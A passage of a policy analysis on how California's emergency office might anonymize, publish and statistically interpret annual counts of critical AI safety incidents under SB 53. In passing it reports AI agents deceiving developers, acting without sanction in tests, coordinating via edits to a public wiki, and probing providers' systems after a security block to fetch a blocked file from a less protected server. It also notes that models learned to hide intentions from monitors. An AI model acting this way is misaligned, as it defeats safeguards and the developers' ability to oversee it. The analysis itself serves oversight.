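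The two guides also differ on whether companies need protection. The federal guide explicitly covers businesses, and it distinguishes privacy, which belongs to individuals, from confidentiality, which can also belong to companies. The CalHHS guidelines protect individuals. They allow a department to publish, without further checks, how many cases of mental illness each general hospital treated, because the number reveals nothing about the patients. A children's hospital would need a check, since readers would know that the patients were children. Followed literally, these guidelines would let Cal OES publish incident counts beside developers' names, but the word "anonymized" in SB 53 prevents this.

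The CalHHS guidelines are more useful for protecting people who were hurt. They warn that rare events such as plane crashes are hard to hide because so much about them is already public. The same would be true of the May injury, so the report should omit the injured person's age and medical condition.

The federal guide's advice to ask both respondents and data users what they need, and to make one person or panel responsible for checking releases, would suit Cal OES well. The guide also recommends telling the public which type of rule an agency uses but keeping the exact threshold secret. Keeping it secret would achieve little here, because with about five developers a reader could guess it in a few tries.

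Cal OES could also ask developers for permission to publish a figure it would otherwise withhold. Federal agencies sometimes get written waivers from businesses for this purpose, and according to the guide, waivers are most useful when only a few are needed. In the invented year, Alder might agree to a separate count for loss of control because the injury was already in the news. That would also reveal the deception count, which is safe because three developers contributed to it. Even with Alder's permission, Cal OES probably couldn't print its name, since SB 53 requires anonymized information and makes no exception for consent.

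### Anonymous totals in other fields

Other governments also publish anonymous incident reports, but these usually cover more organizations, which makes each one harder to identify. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, publishes annual national totals for thefts, losses and releases without naming the laboratories involved. More than 200 organizations are registered, so readers can infer little about which one was responsible for a particular release.

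ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly summary of major telecom outages that national authorities have reported. It groups the outages by causes such as system failures, human errors and malicious actions, without naming operators or countries. Some earlier editions also briefly described individual outages, giving the duration and the number of affected connections only in broad ranges. Cal OES could also use ranges for its less important figures. Describing individual incidents would be riskier for Cal OES, because one of five companies is easier to recognize than an operator in one of more than two dozen countries.

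### Whether to name developers

The main argument for anonymity is that it avoids punishing companies for finding problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports to governments for this reason. They also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say little. Publishing totals by company name could make this worse. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have ten episodes of deception by their AI agents in a year, but Alder checks all of its agents' activity and Birch checks a tenth. Alder would find ten episodes and Birch about one, so a table that named them would make Alder look ten times as dangerous even though it was more careful.

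Another reason to withhold a developer's name is that identifying one whose monitoring has just failed could tell attackers where to look. This risk is smaller once the developer has fixed the problem, and it will often have had months to do so by the time an annual report appears.

Naming developers would make it easier to hold them to account. Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Anonymous totals do little for accountability or competition. If a report gives only a total of four incidents, a hospital can't use it to choose between Alder's model and Birch's, and neither company gains customers by having fewer incidents. Names would also prevent readers from blaming the wrong company.

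Public discussion can also produce insights that a government office would miss. Arnold and Llerena observed that academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors all asked useful questions after the Hugging Face attack. They could ask them because OpenAI had identified itself and described what happened. An anonymous entry would have given them little to discuss.

The argument about candor is weaker when reporting is mandatory, because a developer that finds a critical safety incident has to file whether or not it fears embarrassment. California already requires self-driving car companies to report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles, on a form that starts with the manufacturer's name. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Cruise report that gives the date and time of a 2021 collision and identifies the car as a Chevrolet Bolt.

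Naming companies doesn't by itself make these reports very informative. Sandhaus and colleagues found that public crash data often lack the details researchers need, and that companies rarely share more than the law requires. They interviewed twelve employees who work with such data. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The data were also expensive to prepare and could reveal how a company improves its models. The study didn't compare named and anonymous reporting, so it doesn't show whether companies would disclose more anonymously. But removing names wouldn't address the employees' main concern, because competitors could still learn from the data.

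Self-driving cars also differ from AI agents in how likely outsiders are to notice an incident. A collision on a public road usually has witnesses, so a company that doesn't report it risks getting caught. When an agent deceives its developer on the developer's own computers, there may be no one outside the company who knows. Concern for its reputation could then influence how hard the developer looks for incidents and whether it reports doubtful ones. Mandatory reporting therefore weakens the case for anonymity less for private deception than for incidents in which someone is hurt.

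A sensible compromise would be to name the developer when an incident kills or injures someone and keep the deception cases anonymous. The federal guide notes that some of the business data governments collect for regulation are public. But the Legislature would have to amend SB 53 first.

### A specimen report

Under the current law, Cal OES could summarize the invented year on one page. The example below keeps the two zeros because no developer had incidents in those categories. It combines loss of control with deception so that the only other figure includes incidents from three developers. Readers can't tell that someone was injured, which is a serious loss. Legislators who want to know would have to ask Cal OES to share the filings confidentially.

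The specimen also leaves out the number of developers that reported. If Larkspur knew that three had reported, it could subtract its own incident and conclude that one of the others had reported exactly two. The specimen gives figures for filings outside the total as "fewer than five", which could include zero.

> California Governor's Office of Emergency Services
>
> Critical safety incidents: annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, January 1, 2028
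>
> Cal OES counted four critical safety incidents among the filings it finished reviewing between December 1, 2026 and November 30, 2027. The next report will begin with reviews finished on December 1, 2027.
>
> | Kind of incident | Number |
> |---|---|
> | Compromised model weights that led to death or injury | 0 |
> | Catastrophic harm | 0 |
> | Loss of control or deception of the developer (combined) | 4 |
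> | Total | 4 |
>
> Cal OES counts related actions by one model, or by a coordinated group of agents, as one incident. If several people or companies report the same incident, it counts once.
>
> On November 30, fewer than five filings were awaiting review. Cal OES reviewed fewer than five others that did not meet the legal definition. No developer used a federal reporting rule in place of California's.
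>
> Cal OES combined two kinds of incident because separate figures could identify a developer. It also left out technical details that could help someone defeat a developer's security. It did not round or otherwise alter any count in the table.
>
> Developers should store activity logs where their models cannot change them, and should investigate unexplained gaps promptly.
>
> The full report is available at [web address]. To order a printed copy, call [telephone number].

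## Testing the counts for a trend

Suppose Cal OES counts four critical safety incidents in one annual report and eight in the next. People could draw three conclusions, which need very different evidence: that the state counted more incidents, that more incidents happened, and that AI became more dangerous to use.

| Claim | What a reader needs to support it |
|---|---|
| Cal OES counted more incidents | The two totals |
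| More incidents occurred | A rise too large to be chance, plus the same definition, similar detection and similar reporting in both years |
| The technology became more dangerous per unit of use | All of the above, plus a measure of how much use there was |

Even the last claim ignores severity, because a total treats an incident that injures one person the same as one that kills 60.

People will want to use the annual totals to test whether incidents are becoming more frequent. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect incidents like those of 2026 to become "more frequent and consequential" as AI improves, and the Governor of California warned that weak oversight could lead to "more frequent dangerous incidents". Both predictions are about the number of incidents that occur, which may differ from the number the state counts. Nobody can test them against the annual reports until the second one,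 due on January 1, 2028, because the first will have no earlier total to compare with.

### What one total reveals about the underlying rate

Cal OES counts every incident it reviews instead of taking a sample, so it doesn't need statistics to say that it counted more incidents in one year than in another. Predicting future years or judging that conditions have worsened does require statistics, because both depend on the rate at which incidents tend to happen, and the same rate can produce two incidents one year and five the next.

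The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of incidents in a year, the probability of getting exactly n is

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!

If λ is 3, there is a 22% chance of exactly three incidents, a 5% chance of none and an 8% chance of six or more.

The model assumes that incidents happen independently, so that one doesn't make another more likely. The year's total still follows a Poisson distribution if the rate varies during the year. It also does if Cal OES misses some incidents, as long as it misses each one independently and with the same probability, but λ is then the rate of *counted* incidents, which is lower than the rate of actual ones.

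In a Poisson model with a true rate of λ incidents a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. At 95% confidence, a year with no incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to about three a year. A zero in the first report would be good evidence against a rate of ten a year but little evidence against a rate of one.

For other totals, an exact 95% interval runs from the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count that high or higher to the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count that low or lower.

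| Incidents counted | 95% interval for the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 (upper limit only) |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |

A count of three could come from a rate of one incident every 20 months or one every six weeks.

### Comparing two years

Suppose the count rises from three one year to six the next. If the rate didn't change, each of the nine incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like nine tosses of a fair coin. The chance of six or more landing in the second year is 130/512, or about 25%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large change in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.51. Statisticians call this the conditional binomial test, and by convention treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

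The count doubled, but a difference at least this large would occur about half the time even if the rate had not changed. The next table gives the smallest second-year count that would be significant.

| First year | Second year needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.04 |

Improvements are just as hard to establish. If California adopted a strict new safety law and the count then fell from five to zero, the p-value would be 0.06. With five or fewer incidents in the first year, no fall can be significant, because the count can't go below zero.

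A non-significant result doesn't mean that nothing changed. For a rise from three to six incidents, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of more than half to a twelvefold increase. Citing the p-value of 0.51 as proof that AI was no riskier would be as big a mistake as announcing that incidents had doubled.

One can also reasonably argue that legislators shouldn't wait for statistical significance. The 5% convention limits false alarms, but when the possible harm is a catastrophe, a missed warning may do far more harm than a false one. Singer and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because acting early can entrench bad policies and acting late can leave people exposed. The test can't resolve that dilemma, but legislators can use it to judge how much support the count gives their case, which is usually not much with numbers this small.

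### How many incidents it takes to detect a doubling

A test's power is its chance of finding a change that really happened. Researchers often aim for 80%. The square root of a Poisson count gives a quick estimate of how many incidents that takes:

1. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, unless the count is very small.
2. The difference between the square roots of two independent counts therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.
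3. A 5% test with 80% power needs a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, which is about 1.98.
4. If the rate doubles from λ to 2λ, the difference is √(2λ) − √λ, or 0.414 × √λ.
5. Setting 0.414 × √λ equal to 1.98 gives λ ≈ 23.

Cal OES would need roughly 23 incidents in the first year and about 46 in the second to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. It would need about 78 in the first year to detect a 50% increase, and 7 or 8 to detect a tripling.

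The approximation overstates how easily an increase can be detected when counts are small. If the true rate doubled from three to six a year, the exact test would show a significant increase only about 9% of the time.

More years of data make a trend easier to detect. Suppose five annual reports give totals of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Comparing only the first and last years gives a p-value of 0.11, but comparing the first two years combined (5 incidents) with the last two (15 incidents) gives 0.04. Analysts would have to choose that comparison in advance, since anyone who tries enough pairs of years will eventually find a significant difference. The definition of a critical safety incident would also have to stay the same for five years, which looks unlikely given the proposals to widen it.

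### Several incidents with one cause

The independence assumption will often fail, because one mistake can cause several incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that all four of Anthropic's 2026 incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

One cause can also affect several developers. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a similar error at Irregular, one of its testing contractors. A fictional target in an exercise had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. A contractor that made the same error while testing three companies' models could cause three filings in one month.

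Suppose every cause produces exactly three incidents. A rise from 3 incidents to 12 is then a rise from one cause to four, which has a p-value of 0.38. Counting the incidents as independent would give a p-value of 0.04 and make the rise look significant. Detecting a doubling would take about 23 causes in the first year, or 69 incidents.

Counting a coordinated group of agents as one incident removes some of this clustering, but it doesn't help when the same error affects separate agents or companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid handle the problem by treating incidents that share an organization, environment and chronology as related rather than as independent evidence. Cal OES could do something similar by publishing the number of distinct causes. It would first have to ask developers about causes, because the statutory list of items in a filing doesn't include them.

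### Dividing incidents by use

Suppose incidents rise from four to eight while use of the models triples. Incidents per unit of use then fall by one third, from 4 to about 2.7. A headline about incidents doubling would be true, even though a user's risk would appear to have fallen.

That drop could also be due to chance. If the risk per unit had stayed the same, the expected number for the second year would be three quarters of the 12 incidents, or nine. The actual number was eight, and the p-value is about 0.70. The counts are therefore not good evidence that the technology became safer or more dangerous.

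Exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, is also hard to define for AI. The invented figures below all describe the same rise from four incidents to eight.

| Measure of exposure | First year | Second year | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent operation | 10 million | 30 million | Down by a third |
| Frontier models in use | 8 | 16 | None |
| Large training runs | 20 | 25 | Up by 60% |

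Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the measure afterward.

The number of customers would be an especially poor measure of exposure, because nearly all the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied happened during training, testing or experiments, and only one involved a deployed agent. The Anthropic incidents each involved a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Hours of autonomous operation, including training and testing, would fit these events better.

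The UK AI Security Institute's tests are a rare case where the number of runs is known. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, about a sevenfold difference per run. Nobody could calculate that difference from a list of incidents alone. But the actions were concentrated in 10 runs, so they were far from independent. The institute had also turned off safety filters, so the rates describe those tests and not ordinary use.

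### The same problem with vehicles

US regulators already have this problem with cars that drive themselves or assist the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving these systems. The agency has years of experience reading such counts, and its dashboard had data through May 15, 2026.

NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, and that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". Companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have made, how many are operating or how far they travel, so the agency doesn't adjust crash counts for exposure. A company with more cars on the road will tend to have more crashes even if each car is safer.

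Companies also differ in how well they detect incidents. NHTSA explains that some companies send it fuller data sooner because their vehicles transmit information automatically. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks later, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers to look for incidents if they have the technical means. SB 53 doesn't require developers to look for incidents either.

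Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the underlying mistake is to treat data collected for oversight as if they were designed for comparing systems. They also discuss California's reports on "disengagements", in which a test vehicle stops driving itself. Companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the state later changed the reporting rules, which makes it hard to compare companies or years. Lin and colleagues don't estimate any risks, and they acknowledge that their proposals need more study outside driving. But their argument hardly depends on anything specific to cars, since a company that runs more agents has more opportunities for an incident, just as one that drives more miles has more opportunities for a crash.

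They still regard crash reports as valuable for finding problems, and they point to studies that go further by adding mileage. One study compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. Waymo took part in that study and supplied the mileage, so the company with the best exposure data had an interest in the result. Cal OES would face the same difficulty.

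Pooling the data across companies might reduce that difficulty. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, combined mileage from several manufacturers to study driver-assistance systems. Some manufacturers collected mileage by remote transmission and others at dealer visits, but the results still agreed with earlier research. AI developers could likewise report their hours of agent operation to a trusted body, and Cal OES could publish only the industry's total.

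The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, used the crash data to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers and then asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports. Collecting exposure data now would be easier for California than reconstructing it after several reports have appeared.

### Changes that look like trends

A total can change substantially without any change in how many incidents occur. Here are four invented examples.

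| What changed | What really happened | Totals in the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of reviews | 5 incidents each year | 3, then 7 |
| Detection | 10 deceptions each year | 2, then 10 |
| Definition | 3, then 4, under the original definition | 3, then 12 |
| One developer | Alder rises from 1 to 13; the other four fall from 4 to 2 | 5, then 15 |

The last three rises all pass the 5% test. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in measurement.

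#### Timing of reviews

In the first example, Cal OES finishes reviewing only three of the first year's five incidents before its cutoff, so the other two move to the next report. Listing incidents by the year they occurred would correct this, but the latest year's count would always be a little low until Cal OES finished the remaining reviews, and a reader could mistake that for an improvement.

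#### Better detection

More thorough monitoring can make one year look worse than another, just as it can make one company look worse than another. In the second example, Larkspur checks a fifth of its agents' activity in the first year and finds two of their ten deceptions. The next year, the agents again commit ten deceptions, but Larkspur checks all their activity and finds all ten.

This is plausible. Later searches revealed much more of what OpenAI's agents had done in 2026 than the company had first disclosed. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes six independent investigations that found the agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. People discovered this activity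 in September, but it had taken place earlier.

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said that reviewing its "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months. If it finds reportable incidents from 2026, it could report them in 2027, which would raise the second annual total and make 2026 look safer than it was.

Automated monitoring misses some problems that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those were ordinary service failures, not critical safety incidents, but the result suggests that a count can depend on how easily staff and customers can report a problem.

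Developers can also get worse at detecting deception. Anthropic found that grading a model on its visible reasoning had "substantially damaged" the company's ability to monitor one line of models. In an earlier experiment, penalizing bad thoughts taught models to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. A developer that trained its models this way could report fewer deceptions because it had become worse at detecting them.

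#### A changed definition

In the third example, the Legislature removes the injury requirement for loss of control, and the count rises from 3 to 12. Only 4 of the 12 would have qualified before the change, so the fair comparison is between 3 and 4. A reader who compared 3 with 12 instead would find a significant rise.

Cal OES could avoid the confusion by counting incidents under both definitions for several years. That would take little extra work, because the older definition is narrower and reviewers would only need to mark which incidents met it. Changes to Cal OES's incident categories could cause the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the technology of their day can leave most new cases under "other", while revising them breaks comparisons with earlier years.

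#### One developer behind the rise

In the last example, Alder accounts for the whole increase, and the other four companies together had fewer incidents than before. Alder might have released a badly designed agent, or it might simply have started looking harder for incidents. The sensible response is to find out what happened there. The total alone would make this look like an industry-wide problem that called for new rules for everyone.

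Anonymous reports would be more useful if they included the number of developers with at least one incident. If that number stayed the same while total incidents tripled, readers would know that the rise hadn't come from more developers having incidents. They still couldn't tell whether one developer was responsible.

### What small totals can still show

One incident can be important without any statistical test. If Cal OES reports its first case of compromised weights leading to an injury, readers will know that this can happen in practice. Legislators can ask how it happened and whether the same weakness exists elsewhere, but they can't conclude that such cases are becoming more common, since a first incident is compatible with a low, steady rate.

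A very large jump can also rule out some innocent explanations. Suppose the count rises from 3 to 60. If incidents are independent, the rate of counted incidents rose at least 6.5-fold, allowing for chance. Moving from checking a fifth of activity to checking all of it would explain only a fivefold rise, though combined with more use it might explain the whole jump. Anyone claiming that AI had become more dangerous per unit of use would have to show that use hadn't grown enough to make up the difference.

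Readers can also compare the state's total with the number of incidents that became public in other ways. Mission Local reported that Cal OES considered the largest known attack to be below the threshold, and Lemieux and Abouzeid believe that nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside SB 53's definition. A gap between the two counts would therefore be weak evidence that companies were failing to report, and stronger evidence that the definition excludes much of what people worry about.

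### Comparing public incident records

Several other records could serve as a second series, but they count different things.

| Record | What goes into it | Main difference from the Cal OES total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Covers all kinds of AI, takes public submissions |
| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | Events in reputable media that led to defined kinds of harm | Excludes near misses, depends on news coverage |
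| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or might cause harm | Includes controversies well below SB 53's thresholds |
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026 | Includes tests and simulations, needs a primary source |
| Transluce's dataset | Traces that AI agents left in public web records | Doesn't depend on developers' disclosures |

The first three are useful for seeing what kinds of problems people report across AI as a whole, but they would be poor checks on the Cal OES total because a rise in wrongful arrests from facial recognition would increase their counts without involving a frontier model. The counts also depend on how much effort people put into reporting. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit more reports, so an enthusiastic volunteer could create an apparent trend.

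Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection is much closer to SB 53's subject, but they state that it can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is. They included only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own disclosures, saying they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the independent research laboratory Transluce analyzed records from urlquery.net, a website-scanning service, to find out what agents had been doing on the web. It identified three occasions between May 25 and June 21, 2026 when agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried unsuccessfully to exploit weaknesses in the providers' systems. One agent sent probes minutes after a security service blocked its download from an Australian health agency, then fetched the same public file from a less protected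 server.

The dataset moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Transluce didn't need any company's permission to do this. By contrast, Mission Local reported that OpenAI had restricted the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack to an 18-day period, even though the company had detected unusual activity in May. An annual count of such traces could reveal a change that developers had missed or preferred not to announce.

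Public traces of agents' activity exist only if that activity reaches a service that keeps public records, and a company could disappear from them by using different tools. Transluce connected only two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. A failed probe of a statistics website is also far less serious than a critical safety incident. If such traces tripled while the Cal OES total stayed at zero, that would be a good reason to investigate what agents were doing, but it wouldn't prove that a reportable incident had gone unreported.

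Public records also overlap. One well-publicized attack could appear in all five, so they might agree only because they include the same news story. The best comparison would check which individual events Cal OES had counted. The agency could help without naming a company, for example by reporting how many of its incidents were already public.

### The added figures that would help most

Cal OES could make its totals far easier to interpret by adding a few figures that SB 53 does not require, though it permits most of them.

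| Figure | What it would help readers judge | Can Cal OES publish it under current law? |
|---|---|---|
| Filings received, reviewed and rejected | Whether a change came from developers, a backlog or the agency's decisions | Yes |
| Number of developers that reported | Whether a rise was widespread | Yes, if it doesn't identify anyone |
| Exposure | Whether risk per unit of use changed | Yes, as a pooled total, but it can't require developers to supply the data |
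| Counts under a stable definition | Whether a rise came from a change in the law | Yes |

The number of filings is the easiest to add. Developers and the public submit them through Cal OES's own portal, so the agency already has the figures. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not forbid Cal OES from adding other totals that meet the law's confidentiality limits. The exemption from public-records requests protects the filings themselves, not a count of them. If filings rose from 5 to 20 while counted incidents stayed at 3, readers would know that developers had become more cautious or that the agency was rejecting more cases. Separate figures for developers and the public would keep a surge in mistaken public submissions from looking like a change in the industry.

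Publishing the number of developers that reported is riskier when the total is small, because a rival could combine that number with its own count. Cal OES could publish the number for blocks of several years, or say only whether more than half of the covered developers had reported.

Exposure data would help the most but are the hardest to get. Cal OES can add questions to its incident form, but developers with no incidents never fill it in, and an exposure total that left them out would make the industry look more dangerous than it was. Large developers' summaries of internal-use risk might include some usage figures, but SB 53 restricts those summaries to staff who need to see them, and smaller developers don't have to send any. Cal OES could ask all covered developers to report their hours of agent operation voluntarily, but California would need to change the law to be sure of getting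 them.

According to CalMatters, the Governor's advisers recommended in November that developers be required to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be a reasonable measure of exposure for incidents involving internal research agents, but not for incidents involving agents that customers use. It would be better if developers also disclosed what share of the activity they monitored, because the number of reported incidents could rise simply if monitoring went from 20% to 100%.

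Cal OES can help keep the definition stable because it controls how it counts incidents, but it doesn't control what the statute covers. It can keep its counting rule unchanged, and recalculate earlier totals if it has to revise the rule. If the Legislature widens the definition, the agency can keep reporting the old count beside the new one. It would need no new legal power to do this, but it would have to start marking incidents in its records before the change takes effect, because it may not have enough information to do so later.
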